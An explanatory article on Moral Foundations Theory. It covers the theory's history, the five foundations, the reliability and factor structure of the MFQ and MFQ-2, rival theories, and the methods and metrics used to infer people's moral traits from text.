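# Moral Foundations Theory and the prediction of moral traits from text and social media

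## The five moral foundations and what it means to predict them

According to Moral Foundations Theory, a theory in social psychology, people judge right and wrong mainly through quick intuitions, which fall into several distinct kinds called moral foundations. The original five are Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph published the first version of the theory in 2004, and Haidt and Jesse Graham developed it over the following decade. People differ in how much weight they give each foundation, and researchers in psychology and computer science have tried to infer those differences from what people write. Some now ask similar questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots.

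### Origins

Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading figure in moral psychology in the late twentieth century, held that morality comes down to justice. On his account, children's understanding of fairness matures in stages as they practise seeing situations from other people's points of view. Respect for authority and loyalty to the group appear partway through this development, as attitudes to outgrow. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that an ethic of care develops alongside the ethic of justice and does not derive from it, and Kohlberg eventually agreed. Both still took morality to be about how individuals ought to treat one another.

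The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought this left out most of the world. He argued, based on research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, that people talk about morality in three "ethics". His collaborator Jensen (2011), in *The Cultural Development of Three Fundamental Moral Ethics*, defines each ethic by its concept of a person. In the ethic of Autonomy, a person is an individual with needs and rights; in Community, a member of a family, school or nation, with duties that come with the role; and in Divinity, a spiritual being who should seek purity and avoid degradation. Jensen interviewed 80 religious liberals and conservatives in India and the United States. When asked about suicide during a terminal illness, conservatives in both countries often answered that God gives life and only God should take it, while many liberals answered that nobody should have to bear such pain. Across all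 the interview topics, the two groups differed in their use of Autonomy and Divinity but not of Community.

Haidt's early work concerned how people reach moral judgements. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people who hear it say at once that the pair did wrong. They then look for reasons, find that the story rules each one out, and keep their verdict anyway. Haidt concluded that intuition usually produces the judgement and that reasoning comes afterwards, mostly to justify it to others. In an earlier experiment, Haidt and two colleagues had asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. How much it would bother people to watch the act predicted their verdicts better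 than whether they thought it hurt anyone. These are taboo cases, where gut feeling is probably strongest, and Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

To find out how many kinds of moral intuition there are, Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, compared five books and articles: two on what all cultures share, two on how cultures differ, and one on the beginnings of morality in other primates. From each work they listed the social situations that people or chimpanzees react to with clear approval or disapproval, then counted how many works mentioned each one. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy came up in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity as a fourth because so much religious law regulates food, sex, washing and the handling of corpses. They mentioned loyalty to one's group only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth.

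By 2007, when Haidt and Graham published *When Morality Opposes Justice*, loyalty had become a separate foundation and the list had reached five, though later accounts often credit all five to the 2004 paper. Haidt and Graham also matched the list to Shweder's scheme, with Care and Fairness under Autonomy, Loyalty and Authority under Community, and Purity under Divinity. The match is less impressive than it looks because Shweder's work was among the five that Haidt and Joseph had tallied. Tallying earlier work is a sensible way to pick candidate foundations, but it doesn't measure anything in people's minds.

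Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek then measured how endorsement of the foundations varies with politics, reporting four studies in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009). Liberals endorsed Care and Fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more evenly. Researchers therefore often group Care and Fairness as the individualising foundations and the other three as the binding foundations.

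### The five foundations

Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, and supposedly evolved in response to a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly. The problems in the table follow *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), the fullest academic statement of the theory.

| Foundation | Virtue | Vice | Problem it supposedly answers | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
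| Care | Kindness, compassion | Harm, cruelty | Protecting children through a long period of dependence | Anger at a stranger who kicks a dog |
| Fairness | Justice, honesty, trustworthiness | Cheating | Gaining from cooperation without falling prey to cheats | Resentment of a flatmate who never pays a share of the bills |
| Loyalty | Patriotism, self-sacrifice for the group | Betrayal | Holding a coalition together against rivals | Fans' contempt for a player who joins the rival club |
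| Authority | Obedience, deference, respect | Subversion | Getting on with those above and below in a hierarchy | Disapproval of a pupil who swears at a teacher |
| Purity | Temperance, chastity, piety, cleanliness | Degradation | Avoiding infection from waste, bad food and sick people | Disgust at the idea of eating a dead pet |

Some papers use the names Harm, Ingroup and Sanctity for Care, Loyalty and Purity.

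Graham and colleagues distinguish the original triggers of a foundation from its current ones. Care was originally triggered by the distress of one's own child, but baby seals, cartoon characters and news of distant famines now trigger it too. A vending machine that keeps people's money can trigger Fairness, making them angry as if it had cheated them. The triggers of Purity have changed the most, from rotting meat to sexual conduct and, on this account, even to immigrants. The topic of a text therefore doesn't determine which foundation the text draws on. Single words can be ambiguous too. Haidt and Joseph point out that "honour" can mean integrity (part of reciprocity), chivalry (part of hierarchy) or chastity (part of purity).

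### What the theory claims

Graham and colleagues reduce the theory to four claims and say that psychologists would have to abandon it if any claim proved false.

One claim is that the foundations are innate, by which Graham and colleagues mean "organized in advance of experience" and not fixed for life. They compare this to a first draft that experience then revises. They illustrate it with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had never shown any fear of snakes. After one video of an adult monkey recoiling from a plastic snake, the young monkeys feared the snake too, but a video of an adult recoiling from plastic flowers did not make them fear the flowers. Evolution had prepared them to learn one fear and not the other. Graham and colleagues expect moral learning to be similarly uneven, with children learning vengefulness easily and love of their enemies only with great effort. The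 experiment shows that prepared learning exists, but because it is about fear, it gives no direct support to any of the five foundations.

According to Moral Foundations Theory, children begin with the same moral foundations, which culture then revises. For example, a girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods throughout her childhood, and as an adult she bows to a respected politician without thinking about it. A girl in a secular American household begins with the same Authority foundation but gets no such training, and may grow up suspicious of authority.

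The third claim, from Haidt, is that intuition comes first and reasoning second. The last is pluralism, the view that morality has more than one root. Haidt and Joseph compared morality to taste. The world's cuisines differ enormously, but they all have to please tongues with the same few kinds of receptor. Graham and colleagues expected the list of five foundations to change, and in 2023 a revised questionnaire replaced Fairness with Equality and Proportionality. Critics also question other parts of the theory, and some hold that all moral judgement reduces to concern about harm.

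Moral Foundations Theory describes what people treat as moral matters, not what is right, and a strong moral reaction can serve bad ends as easily as good ones. Haidt and Joseph give the example of racism, which adults can teach by stirring disgust at a group's supposed dirtiness or anger at its supposed cheating. Propaganda that does this draws on Purity and Fairness, so a program that labels it with those foundations is correct, and the label doesn't imply approval.

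### Four meanings of "detecting" a foundation

Researchers who say they detect moral foundations in language may have quite different goals. For example, a woman might post on a social network, "Twenty years at that plant and they fired him by text message."

A researcher may want to know which foundations the words of a text express. In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a labelled collection of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, annotators learn to look for explicit signals of moral sentiment and to guess at an author's intentions only where they can strongly defend the guess. The post contains no moral word, so an annotator who applied this rule strictly might mark it "non-moral". One who allowed a little inference would probably choose Fairness, since the man served for a long time and was treated badly in return.

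The reader's reaction to the post is a separate thing to predict. A retired union organiser may see a betrayal (Loyalty), a friend of the man may see cruelty (Care), and a manager may see a clumsy but ordinary dismissal. Such differences are partly systematic. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) analysed 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators. Some annotators applied moral labels more often than others, and a program given the annotator's identity along with the text predicted the labels better than one given only the text. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of how people across cultures judge offensive language, also found that labelling differed between groups of annotators from different regions or with different moral values.

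The author's moral trait is how strongly she endorses each foundation in general. The woman might care most about Authority and Purity and only moderately about Fairness, and have written the post because the man is her brother. A researcher cannot tell this from one post and needs a separate measure of her values to check any guess against. In *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) paired 107,798 Facebook posts from 2,691 people with their answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the standard self-report measure. They found that language carried information about moral traits, more for some foundations than for others.

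Finally, the target may be the average of a group. In *Moral Discourse in the Twitterverse*, Sterling and Jost (2018) analysed 11 million tweets from nearly 25,000 US residents. Liberals expressed Fairness concerns more often than conservatives, who were more likely to express concerns about Loyalty, Authority and Purity. In a study like this, the woman's post is one of millions. Posts from her town might lean towards Care that month whatever she believes. With so many tweets, even a tiny difference between groups can be statistically significant and still be useless for guessing any one member's values.

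So the same twelve words could yield "non-moral", "Loyalty", "Authority and Purity" and "Care" without contradiction. Language models complicate this because they can be the reader or the author. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) separates work that trains models on moral data from work that examines the moral leanings of the models' own answers. The second kind resembles the search for an author's trait, except that a model may not have one.

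### From words to a person's values

Anyone who infers a person's moral traits from their writing relies on a chain of five premises:

1. People have such traits. They differ from one another in how strongly they endorse each foundation, and the differences last.
2. Questionnaires measure those traits, and not just a wish to look good or a habit of agreeing with whatever the form proposes.
3. The traits affect language. Someone who cares a great deal about Purity writes differently, in ways that their job, their friends and the week's news do not drown out.
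4. Software can read the relevant language, including irony, quotation and posts like the one about the plant, in which the moral point goes unstated.
5. The result holds for new people and places, beyond the platform, country and year that supplied the data.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. If people who value Care post mostly about football, a program could label every post exactly as a careful human would and still be unable to predict the writers' moral traits.

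### R², AUROC and F1

Studies of these steps report their success in different units, and three of them recur.

R² is the share of the variation in people's scores that a prediction accounts for. Suppose four people score 1, 2, 4 and 5 on Purity. Their average is 3, and the squared distances from it (4, 1, 1 and 4) add up to 10. If a program predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4, its squared errors add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. Guessing the average for everybody gives an R² of 0, and a program that does worse than that on new people has a negative R².

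Even with two good instruments and a moderate link between trait and language, R² can be low because losses build up at each step. Suppose questionnaire scores correlate at 0.8 with the true trait (1 would be a perfect match), the trait correlates at 0.4 with a person's moral language, and the software's reading correlates at 0.8 with that language. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the software's reading will correlate with the questionnaire scores at 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.26. The best straight-line prediction then has an R² of roughly 0.07, the square of that correlation, and leaves about 93 percent of the differences in questionnaire scores unexplained.

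AUROC suits predictions that sort people into two classes. In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) collected questionnaire answers and a month of web or smartphone records from 7,633 Americans. They split the scores for each foundation at the median into "High" and "Low", and tested their classifier on people whose records it had not seen in training. AUROC is the probability that such a classifier ranks a random High person above a random Low one. If it gives two High people 0.8 and 0.4, and two Low people 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four High-Low pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5. Splitting at the median loses information, because someone a single point above it counts as High just as the highest scorer does.

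F1 is common in studies of text, where the category of interest is often rare. Suppose 10 of 100 posts express Purity, and a classifier flags 8 posts, 6 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are correct, is 6/8 or 0.75. Its recall, the share of Purity posts that it found, is 6/10 or 0.6. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or 0.67 in this example. Accuracy can be misleading when a category is rare. A classifier that never flags anything would be right about 90 of the 100 posts, but its F1 would be 0. Ren and colleagues chose F1 for this reason, as only about 9 percent of the annotations in their tweets marked Purity. Their standard classifier scored 0.96 at recognising that Purity was absent from a tweet and 0.34 at recognising its virtue when an annotator had seen it.

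## Whether the foundations are real and measurable traits

Researchers who predict people's moral traits from text usually check the predictions against the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham, Nosek and colleagues validated in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011). Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced its successor, the MFQ-2, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). Researchers who use either questionnaire to measure traits assume that people have lasting differences in how strongly they endorse each foundation, and that their answers reveal those differences.

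### How the questionnaire works

The MFQ has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, in two halves. In the relevance half, people rate how much certain considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). The considerations include whether someone suffered emotionally (Care), whether some people were treated differently from others (Fairness) and whether someone did something disgusting (Purity). In the judgement half, people use another six-point scale to agree or disagree with moral statements, such as that every child needs to learn respect for authority (Authority), that people should stand by relatives who have done wrong (Loyalty), and that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit none (Fairness). Two further unscored items are used to identify people who answer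 without reading.

A foundation's score is either the sum of its six answers (0 to 30) or their average (0 to 5). Someone who answers the Care items with 3, 4, 2, 5, 3 and 4 scores 21, or 3.5 on average. According to the self-scoring version of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on Care, 20.5 on Fairness, 16.0 on Loyalty, 16.5 on Authority and 12.6 on Purity.

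Relevance ratings record how people think they make moral judgements, and people may be wrong about this. A man may sincerely rate disgust as irrelevant and still condemn a family for eating its dead dog. Judgement items come closer to recording actual moral judgements, but they mix intuitions with opinions on particular topics. Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?* (2016), conceded that many items measure attitudes that people build on the foundations rather than the foundations themselves.

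The six items of a scale should also agree with one another, since they supposedly measure one thing. Psychologists usually check this with Cronbach's alpha. For items that vary equally, it depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If six items correlate at 0.27 on average, alpha is 1.62/2.35, or 0.69. With only two such items it would be 0.43. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.7.

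*The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a plan for a study of charitable giving, lists the MFQ's published alphas, which are just under 0.7 for Care and Fairness. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, found similar values among 428 British voters. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a 20-item short form in Dutch to 1,496 students in Ghent and got much worse results.

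| Foundation | MFQ, published values | MFQ, Harper and Rhodes | Short form, De Buck and Pauwels | MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Fairness | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.41 | Equality 0.87, Proportionality 0.78 |
| Loyalty | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Purity | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The MFQ-2 alpha values come from a mostly American sample. They seem to be high partly because some items nearly repeat one another. Three of the six Care items are versions of the idea that caring about people who suffer is a virtue or a duty, and this repetition raises alpha without covering more of what Care means. *Moral Foundations' Methodological Foundations*, a review of 539 works that used the older MFQ, found that only 61 percent of the studies reported alpha.

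### How many factors the answers contain

A scale can be reliable without measuring a separate trait. Researchers test whether the five foundations are distinct using factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying variables, or factors, that could produce the correlations among the items. If the theory is right, people's answers to the six Care items should correlate more strongly with each other than with their answers to the Loyalty items, and the same should be true of the other foundations.

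Graham, Nosek and colleagues found that a model with five factors fitted their data better than models with one or two. Scores on the five foundations also correlated with other measures as they expected from the theory: Care with empathy, Fairness with valuing social justice, Loyalty with concern for national security, Authority with respect for tradition, and Purity with sensitivity to disgust and attendance at religious services. But the participants were mostly American volunteers on a research website, and all answered in English. A model can also fit better than the alternatives and still fit poorly. Later studies in other countries confirmed the five-factor model, but Atari and colleagues acknowledge that its fit was well below conventional standards.

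Two psychologists at the University of Oregon tested the five-factor model by giving the 20-item short form to students in 27 countries. In each of the first nine countries they analysed, the model estimated a correlation above 1 between at least two of the foundations. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the result suggests that the answers held fewer than five distinct patterns. When they pooled the nine countries and relaxed the model, only 10 of the 20 items belonged mainly to the foundation they were supposed to measure. The short form and the fixed order of the questions probably made the results worse, since a fixed order can inflate correlations between neighbouring items.

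Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) reached the opposite conclusion with the same short form. They divided their samples into WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and all others, and found the same five factors in both groups. Atari and colleagues object to the division because societies are WEIRD to different degrees. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can hold for a large pooled group and fail in particular countries within it.

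Studies that start from the data instead of the theory have found different numbers of factors. Harper and Rhodes added nine items about liberty and settled on three factors, which they called traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Their statistical test suggested five, but the last two contained only a few items, so choosing three was partly a judgement call. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, used data from 11,496 people and preferred seven factors. Care and Fairness each remained a single factor, while Loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and Purity split into purity and sanctity.

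Some of this disorder comes from the questionnaire itself. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that the fit improved greatly once their model allowed for the two kinds of item, relevance and judgement. Haidt had already noticed that some people apparently rate almost everything as relevant, which inflates their scores on all five foundations and probably explains the improvement. In an early 40-item version, the 20 relevance items had an alpha of 0.85 when he treated them as a single scale, even though they covered five foundations, compared with 0.73 for the judgement items.

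### The MFQ-2 and the division of Fairness

Atari and colleagues wanted a questionnaire that would work in more countries, and they thought that Fairness mixed two different ideas. If three coworkers share a bonus after one of them did most of the work, one person who cares about fairness may favor equal shares, while another may think the hardest worker should get the most. The MFQ item on inheritance picks up the first view and largely misses the second. The MFQ-2 therefore has separate scales for Equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and Proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution).

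The team wrote 116 candidate items and dropped the relevance format, so people now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. Surveys in the United States, India and Iran helped the team shorten the list, as did another round in the United States, Ecuador and China, chosen because their cultures differ so much. A survey company then gave the remaining 50 items to 3,902 people in 19 more countries, about 205 in each, recruiting by age, gender and political orientation. The final form has 36 items. A last study of 1,410 people, mostly Americans with some Indians and Canadians, brought the total to 25 populations.

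This is a much broader base than the MFQ had, but *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports that the researchers reached only people with enough education to complete an online survey. Kenyan and Nigerian participants also answered in English, which probably skewed those samples further towards the educated.

Equality and Proportionality seem distinct. Their correlation averaged only 0.21 across the 19 countries, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. If they were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation would be strongly negative. The old Fairness scores correlated weakly with both, at 0.33 with Equality and 0.20 with Proportionality, so people with quite different views could have the same moderate Fairness score. However, five of the six Equality items concern money or resources, and the sixth is about sharing rewards equally.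 Equality scores also correlated at 0.56 with support for economic redistribution. The Equality scale may therefore measure an economic opinion as much as a moral intuition.

The six-factor structure fit the data reasonably well across countries. In the strictest version of the test, the comparative fit index, which approaches 1 as a model fits better, was 0.896. Atari and colleagues call that good, though critics had faulted the MFQ for values below 0.90. A few items may also be assigned to the wrong foundation. Agreement that the body is like a temple was associated more with Authority than with Purity, and agreement that a sports team draws its strength from loyalty was associated more with Authority than with Loyalty.

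Differences between national averages on a moral foundations scale do not always reflect differences in moral traits. People in one country may agree with an item more readily than people elsewhere because of its translation or local associations. Psychologists call a measure invariant when it is free of such distortions. Atari and colleagues accepted a scale for comparisons if no more than 25 percent of its item parameters differed across countries. Five scales passed, though Loyalty did so narrowly at 24.6 percent. Purity failed, at 39.5 percent for the baseline level of agreement with its items. Purity, the scale least suited to comparing countries, also showed the largest cultural differences, with much higher scores in societies culturally distant from the United States.

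Across 30 other psychological measures, such as empathy, authoritarianism and religiosity, MFQ-2 scores accounted for an average of 37 percent of the differences between people, compared with 30 percent for the older MFQ. Some of the correlations are odd, such as a positive correlation of 0.43 between Purity and a measure of psychopathy. This may be partly because every MFQ-2 item counts agreement as endorsement, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on every scale.

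De Buck and Pauwels advise against using the short MFQ and recommend that researchers test the MFQ-2 instead. The World Values Survey, which compares public attitudes in many countries, has begun to include the MFQ-2, so larger tests should follow.

### Liberty

Liberty has been a candidate sixth foundation since the early 2010s. Libertarians endorsed the original five foundations relatively weakly but valued freedom highly, which the MFQ did not cover. In 2012, Ravi Iyer and colleagues wrote nine liberty items, some on economic liberty, such as the right to enjoy one's wealth, and others on freedom from other people's rules about how to live. In Harper and Rhodes's British data, the liberty factor consisted entirely of these new items, which suggests that Liberty is distinct from the existing foundations.

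The MFQ-2 has no Liberty scale. "Six foundations" can therefore mean the original five plus Liberty, as in Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, or the six scales of the MFQ-2. A program that assigns text to six foundations may use either list.

### Stability and heritability

A trait has to be stable over time. If someone's Purity score depended mostly on the day they took the survey, no amount of their writing would be enough to predict it.

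MFQ scores are moderately stable over a few weeks. Graham, Nosek and colleagues had students take the MFQ twice, about five weeks apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at roughly 0.7 for four of the foundations and 0.8 for Purity. Other moral judgements are similarly stable. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) describes an experiment in which people judged five dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and judged them again at least eight days later. Their average answers correlated at 0.66. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, expected answers to such dilemmas to be less stable than answers to the MFQ, because the dilemmas are designed to be hard, but found little difference. Rehren also could not easily explain the changes by people having thought of new reasons. At least some of the change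 is probably noise, which averaging over several items reduces.

The main challenge to the foundations' stability over longer periods came from Kevin Smith and colleagues, who surveyed Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010. People's scores changed substantially between the surveys, and there was little evidence that the scores were heritable. Twin studies test heritability by comparing identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the identical twins resemble each other more, researchers infer that genes contribute to the differences between people.

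Haidt accepted the study's design but objected to its measurements. For the first survey, Smith and colleagues had improvised a form with only two items per foundation, all in the relevance format. Three of the ten items were ones that Haidt's team had left out of the 30-item MFQ. In a separate sample of 28,596 people, he found an average alpha of 0.53 for these two-item scales, compared with 0.71 for the four-item scales used in the second survey and 0.74 for the full MFQ's six-item scales. Scales this unreliable would make even a perfectly stable trait look changeable. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, the highest expected correlation between the two surveys is √(0.53 × 0.71), or about 0.61.

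Smith and colleagues defended their two-item scores by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with four-item scores. But the four items included those two, and Haidt got a correlation of 0.74 when he repeated the comparison with random numbers.

His objection to the twin survey is convincing, but it doesn't settle the matter. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Smith later gave the MFQ to the same people three times, and concluded that political orientations were more stable than moral foundations and more likely to shape them than to be shaped by them. On heritability, later evidence favours Haidt. In *Testing Heritability of Moral Foundations* (2023), Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates analysed two samples of twins with a model that separates each foundation from measurement error in its items, and found that all five foundations were strongly heritable.

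Heritability is also weaker evidence about the theory than either side implied, because it concerns differences between people, whereas the theory's claim of innateness concerns what they have in common. A foundation that everyone was born with to the same degree would have zero heritability. Similarly, having two legs is innate, but genes explain hardly any of the differences in how many legs people have, because most come from accidents.

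It is reasonable to call the foundations traits if this means that people's scores keep roughly the same rank order over weeks or months. A high score does not mean that a person will behave in a particular way. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, which used the MFQ in two of its three studies, tries to explain why general values are only weakly linked to everyday behaviour.

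### Harm as the root of moral judgement

Some psychologists accept that people's answers to the MFQ differ but deny that separate foundations lie behind them. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein hold that all moral judgement concerns harm. In their account, set out at length in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017), people compare an act with a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim, and the closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. The theory shares a good deal with Haidt's, since the comparison is quick and intuitive and the template is innate. The judgement depends on perceived harm, which varies with people's culture and beliefs. If they are right, someone who condemns disloyalty or impurity does so because they see a victim.

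Harmless taboo violations are the obvious test of whether people condemn acts for reasons other than harm. Most people condemn the brother and sister in Haidt's story, although its details seem to rule out any harm. Defenders of the foundations conclude that something other than harm explains the condemnation. Supporters of the harm account answer that readers may not believe the details and may suspect that the siblings will suffer later. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward supported this answer in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), finding that people saw victims in supposedly victimless acts even when they had to answer quickly. These perceptions seem too fast to be justifications people invent afterwards.

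Speed alone doesn't show whether people perceive harm or wrongness first, however. Someone might feel that an act is wrong and see a victim an instant later. Gray and colleagues describe the mind as supplying a missing victim once an act seems wrong. Haidt's experiment with Americans and Brazilians, in which discomfort predicted moral judgments better than perceived harm did, is also hard to reconcile with the idea that perceived harm alone explains those judgments.

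A case from India shows how difficult it is to separate the two accounts. Richard Shweder found that Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this violated practices around "death pollution". This looks like a Purity violation, but it also has a victim if the family believes that pollution endangers the father's soul. Spiritual danger can be counted as harm, but the broader the definition of harm, the fewer findings could contradict the claim that all immorality is harm. Atari and colleagues add that accounts with a single root rely mainly on the appeal of simplicity and give no reason why humans should have only one kind of morality.

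A fair test would be whether perceived impurity helps to predict how wrong people find an act after controlling for perceived harm, and whether perceived harm helps after controlling for perceived impurity. The theory's claim that morality has several foundations holds only if each foundation improves the prediction beyond what the others provide.

### Morality as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry agrees that morality has several parts but derives them differently. He argues that humans living in groups face recurring problems of cooperation, which game theory can describe precisely, and that evolution and culture have produced solutions that people call moral. From this he predicts seven moral domains: helping family, loyalty to the group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Curry and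 colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure them, and four studies supported its seven-factor structure.

Curry's group loyalty and deference correspond closely to the Loyalty and Authority foundations. Moral Foundations Theory has no separate foundation for property or bravery, and Curry's theory has no equivalent of Purity, so it too has trouble explaining why people condemn taboo violations. It can explain disapproval of incest by pointing to the problems of family life, but eating a pet that a car has killed does not obviously break any rule of cooperation. Curry could say that people find this disgusting without judging it immoral, though many of the people Haidt interviewed did call such acts wrong.

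Defenders of Moral Foundations Theory can accept much of this challenge because they never claimed that their list was complete, and they have discussed adding ownership. To qualify as a foundation, a concern has to be common when people judge third parties, trigger automatic feelings, be widespread across cultures, show signs of innate preparation and have a plausible evolutionary explanation. The theory's defenders would keep Purity because so many people moralise it. In the 19-country study, Muslims averaged 3.94 on Purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45. These averages show that Purity matters to many people, but not that it evolved as a separate foundation. Likewise, the factors that support Equality and Proportionality show that these concerns matter to people, but not that they evolved separately.

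### The objection to innate modules

Haidt and Joseph originally described the foundations as resting on modules, small mental systems that respond quickly to particular patterns, such as a child in distress. The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland criticized this account in 2011, arguing that a claim of innateness should fit what is known about genes, brains and development, and that an evolutionary story about why a trait would have been useful cannot replace such evidence. They also doubted that the brain contains such separate systems, since its circuits are heavily interconnected and take part in many tasks. They questioned the theory's list of foundations as well, because one could tell similar evolutionary stories about virtues it leaves out.

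Graham and colleagues replied that the theory doesn't depend on modules or any particular view of the brain. It requires only an innate first draft of the moral mind that experience can revise. This answers the argument about brain structure, but a first draft without specified mechanisms is much harder to test. Brain imaging has since provided some support for both sides. Researchers have found that violations of different foundations produce distinguishable patterns of activity, but the patterns spread across the cortex and involve systems that people use for social thinking in general, so they don't look like five separate modules. Distinguishable activity in adults also cannot show what existed before experience.

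A Purity module would explain why people feel disgust at harmless taboo violations before they have a reason for it, but years of learning which acts their community finds disgusting would explain it too.

### What this means for prediction

Much of the dispute over the foundations' origins doesn't matter for predicting questionnaire scores. A text model could predict Purity scores well even if Purity were entirely learned, or were really a sensitivity to certain perceived harms, as long as the differences between people are stable and affect their language.

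Under the usual assumptions about measurement error, even someone who knew everyone's true level of Care could not predict their questionnaire scores with an R² above the reliability of the Care scale, which is about 0.69 with the published MFQ figures and 0.47 with the Dutch short form. A low R² may therefore reflect a poor questionnaire as well as a poor model. But random errors in the scores tend to average out when a model learns from thousands of people.

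Systematic error in participants' ratings can make a model appear to detect morality when it has not. If some participants rate everything highly, for example, the model may simply learn which kinds of writer do so. It may also learn the wrong foundation. In Atari and colleagues' data, the new Authority scores correlated at 0.70 with the old Authority scores, but also at 0.64 with old Loyalty and 0.63 with old Purity. A model that detected only how traditional someone was could predict all three fairly well, so high accuracy on Authority would not show that it had found anything specific to Authority. Researchers would also have to check that its predictions match people's Authority scores better than their Loyalty and Purity scores.

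## Individualising and binding foundations

People who score high on Care usually score high on Fairness too, and scores on Loyalty, Authority and Purity also tend to be correlated. Many researchers therefore combine the five scores into two, one for the individualising foundations (Care and Fairness) and one for the binding foundations (the other three). The grouping was first used to explain why American liberals and conservatives disagree about morality, and most of the evidence for it still comes from research on politics.

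### The reason for the grouping

Graham, Haidt and Nosek introduced the terms "individualising" and "binding" in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*. They start from the idea that a moral system exists to restrain selfishness so that people can live together. An individualising morality, which treats each person as what ultimately matters, does this by protecting individuals directly, through laws and by teaching people to respect one another's rights. A binding morality, which treats the group as what ultimately matters, does it by strengthening groups and institutions and tying people into roles and duties that keep their impulses in check.

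A nurse who discovers that her hospital is hiding a fatal mistake may feel torn between individualising concerns (the danger to patients and their right to the truth) and binding concerns (loyalty to her colleagues and respect for the chain of command).

Purity is the least obvious of the binding foundations, since disgust at rotten meat has nothing to do with holding a community together. Graham, Haidt and Nosek argue that purity rules have social functions beyond hygiene. Rules about food and dress mark who belongs to the group, and rules about sex and greed restrain desires that could cause conflict among its members. The argument is about what the rules do for a society, and a person can feel disgust without thinking of any group.

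They did not expect the grouping to match the political left and right everywhere. Socialist and communist movements have often put the group's welfare above individual rights, and libertarians on the right prize individual liberty.

### How composite scores work

Niemi, Hartshorne and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Values Reveal the Causality Implicit in Verb Meaning*, average a person's Care and Fairness scores into an individualising score, and their Loyalty, Authority and Purity scores into a binding score. Here are both scores for two invented people, on the MFQ's scale from 0 to 5.

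| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Average of all five | Individualising | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Ben | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Anna and Ben have the same overall average but opposite profiles. Some researchers subtract the binding score from the individualising score, which gives +2.5 for Anna and −2.5 for Ben.

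Composites also contain less random error than single scales because they use more items. *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality*, a study of children's films, reports alphas of 0.77 for the individualising composite and 0.89 for the binding one, higher than those of most separate MFQ scales.

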